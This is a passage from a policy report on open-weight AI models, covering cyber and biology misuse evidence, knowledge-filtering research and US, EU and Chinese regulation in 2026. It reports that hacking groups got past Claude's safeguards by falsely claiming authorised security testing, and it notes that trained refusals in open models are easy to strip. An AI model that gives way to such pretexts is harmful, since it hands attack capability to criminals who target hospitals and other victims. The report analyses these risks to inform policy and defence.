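An exploit is also only one part of a crime. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) points out that an attacker still has to get people to visit the malicious page. After that, someone has to find valuable data and turn it into money without getting caught. A model that makes one stage nearly effortless will increase crime by less than the effort saved suggests, unless that stage was what held criminals back.

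### Which models attackers have used

Recorded attacks have mainly involved hosted models. CrowdStrike examined the AI systems used by four hacking groups active between May and August 2026. Most of the models were versions of Claude, and the rest were open-weight DeepSeek models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. One group compromised at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine health care. The groups often got past safeguards by claiming to do authorised security testing. In Campbell and colleagues' study, statements of this kind made models more suspicious of students.

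Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used mostly closed models to plan attacks, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

These cases weaken the claim that keeping weights closed keeps capable AI away from attackers. They also suggest that today's open-weight models add less risk, because an attacker who can deceive Claude has less need of DeepSeek. But they don't show that open weights are harmless. The attackers may have chosen hosted models because those were better or easier to set up, and both advantages shrink as open models improve. If providers shut attackers out, many of those attackers could switch to open models, which limits how much misuse a provider's guardrails can prevent.

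The largest public list, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), had 289 reported attacks since January 2023 by 17 November 2026.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The growth is striking, but some of it may be because the list counts published reports, and journalists and security firms now look harder for AI. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers. AI assisted a person in most of the attacks and ran 25 on its own.

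We can't tell from the list how much misuse involves open weights, because reports name a model in only 119 of the 289 attacks. Suppose 20 of those involved an open-weight model (an invented figure). The share for all 289 could be from 7%, if every unnamed model was hosted, to 66%, if every unnamed model was open-weight.

The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample either. A hosted provider can find misuse in its own records and publish it, but investigators can detect misuse of an open-weight model on an attacker's machine only if they reach that machine or recognise the model's output. CrowdStrike could identify the models because all four groups had left their servers open to the public. More careful attackers would have escaped this count, and they might also prefer models that a provider can't monitor.

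### Why biology is different

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists had designs for successful vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genetic code, but more than a million people had died before the first mass vaccinations. Anthropic cites that pandemic's US vaccine programme to support its warning about biology.

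An attacker also faces physical obstacles. Someone who knows how a virus works may still not know how to keep cells alive in a laboratory, and a model can't do the lab work for them. Researchers therefore run uplift tests, which compare the results of people who work with an AI model with those of people who have only the internet or similar resources.

| Test | Measure | Without the model | With the model |
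|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Accuracy of biologists' written answers, out of 10 | Comparison group | 0.88 points higher |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Score for a written plan to acquire a weapon | 25% | 63% |
| Laboratory trial, 2025 | Novices who completed a set of laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

OpenAI's difference was too small to rule out chance. Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4 found a large effect on written plans, but each group had about ten people or fewer. The third test, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), had 153 novices do real laboratory work that resembled the steps of making a virus. The group with AI was no more likely to finish, though it did better on four of the five individual tasks.

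The tests suggest that models from 2024 and 2025 helped people write about dangerous biology more than they helped novices carry it out. The tests can't rule out a substantial effect in the laboratory, because only nine of the 153 novices finished. The best estimate was that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a decrease) to 2.62. Newer models may help more, and a trained biologist with bad intentions might gain more or less than a novice.

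That uncertainty matters because the possible harm is large. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a deliberate pandemic that kills ten million people, and that AI changes this chance by the same factor as it changes success on one laboratory task. Both assumptions are crude. At a factor of 1.4, AI would add an average of 4,000 deaths a year. At 2.62 it would add 16,200, and at 0.74 it would prevent 2,600. Citing the trial's main result as proof of safety ignores most of that range.

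These trials measured AI assistance in general, so they don't isolate the effect of open weights. To isolate it, we would need to know how much of that help an attacker could get from a guarded hosted model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, and a detailed but wrong answer could waste an attacker's time.

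### Leaving the knowledge out

If trained refusals are easy to remove, a developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered texts about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, and filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated subjects. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after training, failed after much less further training.

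Filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt. An attacker who already had the right documents, or who connected the model to a search tool, could therefore recover some of the help that filtering removed.

The same weakness is useful to a hospital, because an infectious disease ward could supply its own treatment guidelines with each request and the model could work from those. Filtering would hardly affect discharge letters, but it would hurt the model's answers most on unfamiliar cases that the guidelines don't cover, so the ward should test a filtered model on its own questions.

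Modular training is meant to confine sensitive knowledge to a separate set of weights, which the developer can delete before publishing the rest. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this on a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. The method worked better than filtering when some texts were mislabeled, and restoring the knowledge took seven times as much retraining as with an earlier removal method. In principle, a developer could publish the reduced model and offer the complete one to vetted users. Anthropic (2026) calls newer research on modular training possibly promising, but says that testing should settle whether such methods work.

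Both published tests used models less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.2. A larger model might reconstruct missing knowledge from related facts that the filter left in, and neither test can rule that out.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model suits biology much better than computer security. A developer can remove details about a few dangerous viruses and leave most of medicine intact, but finding flaws in code takes the same skills as writing and repairing code. A developer can still choose not to add specialised security training. According to Axios, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 practice at finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Without that training, the model would probably be less useful both to attackers and to a utility company checking its own software.

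External filters do less to prevent misuse. The Next Web reports that Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against written rules. A hospital could use it to supervise its own staff, but an attacker would not install it.

Z.ai instead withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary protection with the ongoing registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest security models. Two weeks may be long enough for a browser maker that ships updates weekly, but it is too short for a hospital that installs them once a month.

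### Attackers against defenders

Firefox also provides the best evidence that AI helps defenders. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in February 2026, more than all sources combined reported in any month of 2025. In April, with access to Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*).

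However, both were hosted models, and Mozilla had Mythos Preview when most attackers didn't. The figures show what defenders can do with a head start, so they support vetted access at least as much as open weights. The case for open weights rests more on teams like Hugging Face's, which hosted models refused to help.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. They may both be right about different defenders. Delangue's argument fits a company that can improve one product for all its customers, while Papadatos's fits an organisation that has to install and test everything itself.

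Lambert argued for the sceptics' view in an autumn post, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. He wrote that even an open release of Mythos in April would have been "fine", bringing more incidents but no sudden leap in risk. A rush of critical flaws and several large reported hacks followed, in what some people called "Black October". Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that experts linked the wave of attacks to powerful new AI models.

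At the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it and that "fine" might understate the disruption. The month's events don't settle whether he is right, because a surge in disclosed flaws can mean defenders are finding them first, and nobody has separated the effect of open-weight models from that of hosted ones. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the absence of catastrophic misuse was not evidence of safety. By the same standard, a bad month is weak evidence against open weights until investigators know which models the attackers used.

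For flaws with a published fix, much depends on speed:

days exposed = days until the fix is installed − days needed to build an attack

A system's exposure is the number of days its owner takes to install a fix minus the number of days attackers need to build an exploit, or zero if the result is negative. Suppose a hospital installs fixes after 30 days. If attackers need 20 days to build an exploit, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If an open-weight model cuts the attackers' time to two days, as in Epoch AI's experiment, the hospital is exposed for 28 days. If the hospital could install every fix within a day, it would not be exposed in either case.

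Other conditions matter too:

| Condition | Defenders gain more if | Attackers gain more if |
|---|---|---|
| Installing fixes | Updates reach nearly everyone within a day or two | Updates take weeks, or old equipment can't accept them |
| Access before release | Defenders have used a comparable model for months | Both sides get the model on the same day |
| What limits attackers | Finding victims and collecting money | Technical skill, which the model supplies |
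| Where the flaws are | In widely used software with a large security team | In thousands of local systems that nobody maintains |

Browser makers meet most of the conditions in the middle column. Many hospitals and utilities fall in the last column, because they run machines for decades and can't interrupt them whenever a fix appears. A local model can help these operators find weak points, but someone still has to repair them or disconnect the machines.

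AISI estimates that open models trail hosted ones by four to seven months in security, which would give defenders about that long to prepare. A water company that needs a year to replace a vulnerable controller would not finish in time, even if it got the strongest hosted model on the first day. A slower release of open weights would help that company more than earlier access to them.

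## Choosing public rules for open-weight models

A water company that needs a year to replace a vulnerable controller would be safer if powerful weights were released more slowly. But Hugging Face was able to investigate the break-in it suffered within hours because capable weights were already public. A government writing rules for open weights has to consider both the risk and the benefit, and it can enforce those rules only on developers and users within its reach.

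It has six main options, which it can combine:

- *No limits.* Developers decide what to publish.
- *Testing before release.* Someone measures what a model could do for an attacker before the weights come out.
- *A capability threshold.* The weights of any model above a set level stay closed.
- *Early access.* Defenders get a new model some time before everyone else.
- *Limits by country of origin.* Some or all users may not run models from particular countries.
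- *A duty to serve defenders.* Hosted providers have to offer vetted access on terms the government sets.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models at a fraction of their cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese developers it accused of stealing American research through distillation.

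On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies replied with their open letter in favour of open weights. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that altered copies are hard to trace. They argue that closed models create single points of failure and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to pay for shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

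Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, with more than 100 companies and other organisations as its first partners. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* presents the Hugging Face investigation as the reason defenders need advanced AI on their own machines, and asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The example supports a narrower claim, because Hugging Face used a model that was already public and its case doesn't show that defenders need a stronger one. The model was also Chinese, which makes the case a better argument against banning Chinese models than for publishing new American ones.

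Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks the results should decide whether open models need special treatment. He doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

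Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them, and Hugging Face distributes them. Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell hosted models, initially stayed off the letter but later signed it. Anthropic also sells hosted models, and in late July it was preparing to go public after being valued at $965 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Masnick (2026), a technology writer, points out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and accuses it of opposing a ban on such models while seeking to ban everything that makes them good.

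The accusation has some basis, because limits on chips and distillation would slow Anthropic's cheapest competitors. But Amodei opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, the measure that would have protected the company most directly.

### How far the fallback argument reaches

The need for a fallback is a good reason to keep existing open-weight models legal. If a government forbids a hospital to run GLM-5.2, the hospital loses that protection, but ransomware gangs still have their copies.

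The need for a fallback is a weaker reason to publish a more capable model. A new release helps only when a job is too hard for the models already available and the defender can't use a stronger one through vetted access, for instance because the evidence has to stay in-house.

Suppose that hosted models refuse or fail in 10,000 investigations a year, and that existing open-weight models can handle 8,000 of them. If vetted access covers 1,700 of the remaining 2,000, releasing a stronger open model would help with only 300, and a government should weigh that benefit against the extra break-ins the release would cause. If vetted access covered only 500, the release would help with 1,500. Providers that make vetted access slow or unreliable therefore strengthen the case for open weights.

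Attackers improve, though, so a fallback that nobody updates loses value. On Mozilla's figures, after a year without new open-weight models, hosted models would be able to handle tasks about eight times as long as open ones can. This is a good argument against stopping releases altogether, but defenders could also follow some way behind if developers published new weights after a delay.

Suppose a rule held weights back until 12 months after a hosted model first reached the same level. In security, the gap is now about six months. At Mozilla's rate of progress, hosted models could then handle tasks about 4.5 times as long as the newest open-weight models could, up from 2.1 times. Defenders would have a weaker fallback, but the water company would have a year to replace its controller before anyone could download a model as capable as the hosted one.

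No single government can impose this delay on everyone. If the United States delayed only American releases, attackers would keep using the stronger Chinese models, while operators that can't use Chinese models would have a worse fallback.

For the same reason, releasing an American open model that is weaker than the public Chinese ones is relatively easy to justify. It offers attackers little they don't already have, and it gives federal contractors an option they may otherwise lack. Regulators should still compare each release with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest models.

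### Testing and thresholds

With no limits, defenders and attackers both get new models as soon as developers finish them. Even the most cautious developer can't change that alone. As Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Companies on both sides of the July dispute support testing before release. OpenAI signed the open letter, then asked Congress in September for mandatory safety rules based on capability, including evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Testing makes defenders wait somewhat longer for new models. For open-weight models, the tester should also remove the model's refusals and train it for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, because attackers can do the same.

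A test does nothing to stop attackers unless some result would prevent the release, so the government also needs a threshold. Computing power is the easiest thing to measure. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate the most advanced models, covers those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A common rule of thumb for training is:

calculations = 6 × weights used per token × number of training tokens

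GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion weights per token, so a model like it would need about 417 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Developers of large open-weight models reported using roughly 15 to 40 trillion in 2025. The bill also counts later training, but that training would have to use many times as much computing as the original run to reach the threshold. The bill would probably not cover a model like the one Hugging Face used, which refused none of CAISI's exploit-development tasks. The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it, even if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing.

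Rules that measure harm are closer to what matters, but the way they define it can exclude the harm open weights are most likely to cause. The July text counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If criminals used one model to attack 1,000 hospitals separately, costing each $2 million, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come close to the threshold.

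Other parts of the bill suit open weights better. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment, so a company couldn't rely on the tests it ran for the hosted version. It also calls for weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, an assessor should count as a benefit the 300 investigations the release would add and leave out the 9,700 that other models already cover.

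A threshold would work better for biology than for security. Few hospitals need a local model that can help design a virus, so withholding the weights of such a model would do defenders little harm. A strict security threshold would also take away the skills a utility needs to check its own software. For security, delaying the release of weights and giving vetted users access in the meantime seems better.

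### Putting defenders first

Early access is already US policy, though it is voluntary for companies. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), invites developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, which the government then helps choose. The order also directs the US cybersecurity agency to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities to get security tools, including these models where appropriate.

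The 30 days are for the government, and the order doesn't say how long partners should have a model before its public release. This omission matters most for open weights, because defenders lose their head start the day the weights are released. A month might be enough for a browser maker, but it would do little to help the water company.

In *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes giving leading AI companies the antitrust protection they want if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The protection would let them cooperate against theft and distillation. With a predictable schedule, a hospital could plan when to test a replacement for its fallback model. Defenders would also have time to prepare, as long as each open-weight model came out long enough after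 the hosted version. The proposal works only if the companies want the protection enough to accept the condition.

A duty to serve defenders would apply to hosted providers, which a government can regulate much more easily than anonymous downloaders. It could require providers to decide emergency requests within hours, explain each rejection and answer appeals, including at night. Anthropic and OpenAI run their schemes for defenders voluntarily, and neither publishes an emergency route. Attackers would gain only if they passed the checks, and the provider could still cut them off. Faster checks would probably let more impostors through, so a government might limit emergency access to organisations that had verified their identity beforehand.

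This option would help many defenders while giving attackers little, and one government can impose it without waiting for others. It wouldn't help teams that have cut their internet connection or can't let their evidence leave the building, so those teams would still need existing open-weight models.

### Limits by country of origin

Hospitals would obey a ban on Chinese models, but criminals would keep their copies. The ban might still inconvenience some attackers, because American cloud companies would have to stop renting out these models. A government could get much of that benefit by requiring those companies to check accounts and watch for misuse, without taking the models away from hospitals.

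Restricting where Chinese models can run makes more sense as a way to protect their users. The House chairs' report recommends keeping the models out of federal systems and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, where a hidden fault could do the most damage. This concern is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with misuse by criminals, so a government should argue for the restriction separately.

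Congress is also considering a milder bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Operators could still choose which models to use, and a better American model would give them more reason to switch than a warning would.

### The law in December 2026

*United States.* No federal statute requires developers to get permission before publishing weights. Executive Order 14409 states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. But ten days after the president signed it, the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release at the government's request.

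*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that approval is now voluntary in name only. It reports that the administration finished its framework for these models in early August but didn't publish it. LawAI, a legal research group, criticises the government's earlier response for relying on legally questionable powers and giving the affected company no due process.

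Secret standards are a particular problem for developers of open-weight models, who need to know the standard before release because they can't withdraw published weights. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it after an objection, as Anthropic did. The uncertainty may also help Chinese developers. A group of senators warned the administration in an August letter that its unpredictable approach gives buyers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

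In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Amazon, which makes the strongest American open-weight model, did not sign.

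State law is more binding but doesn't stop releases. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the largest models to publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it. The biggest developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk. Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out the law will influence rules elsewhere.

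The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, including technical documentation for regulators. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, and must license the model so that anyone can use, change and share it. A licence that makes large commercial users negotiate separately would probably not qualify. Developers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

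The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The EU AI Act presumes this risk when training uses more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities. A model like GLM-5.2 would reach the EU threshold at about 42 trillion training tokens, so the largest open-weight models are near or above it. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft, but the EU Act doesn't forbid publishing the weights.

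A voluntary code on how to comply emphasises safeguards before release because open weights are hard to monitor afterwards, Özcan and colleagues note. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). However, the Commission can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. A hospital that runs a model unchanged doesn't take on the developer's duties, though it may have others if it uses the model for medical decisions.

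China's main rules for generative AI, issued in 2023, apply to both open and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, they focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. A model could therefore meet the content rules and still be good at writing exploits. Chinese officials have reportedly discussed restricting foreign access to some advanced models, so Chinese policy could affect which models a hospital in Ohio can download before American law does.

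### Bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals under consideration in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
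| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before every release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised since July | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |

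A power to block models can work for open weights, as long as the regulator uses it before publication. The regulator can suspend a hosted model after approving it but can't undo an open release, so approving open weights is a harder decision. It would therefore probably approve fewer open models than hosted models of the same ability.

Other proposals show how much a law's effect depends on its wording. A Senate draft reported in September would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A draft that Anthropic circulated in October would let the government block a launch that risked more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage (The Brussels Times (2026), *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI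 bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. This criticism gives some support to those who doubted Amodei's motives in July.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their systems, according to Representative Lieu's office. Developers can't shut down copies running on other people's servers, so this requirement would amount to a ban if applied literally to open-weight models. Lawmakers therefore need to specify whether the law covers them. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes this as a common problem with AI bills, which tend to assume that one company controls how people use its product. In California, open-source developers pointed out such mismatches and persuaded lawmakers to change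 the bills while keeping the bills' safety aims.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it under a Democratic majority.

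Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind hosted ones in security, anyone will be able to download models stronger than today's best hosted ones long before the Act's regular testing begins.
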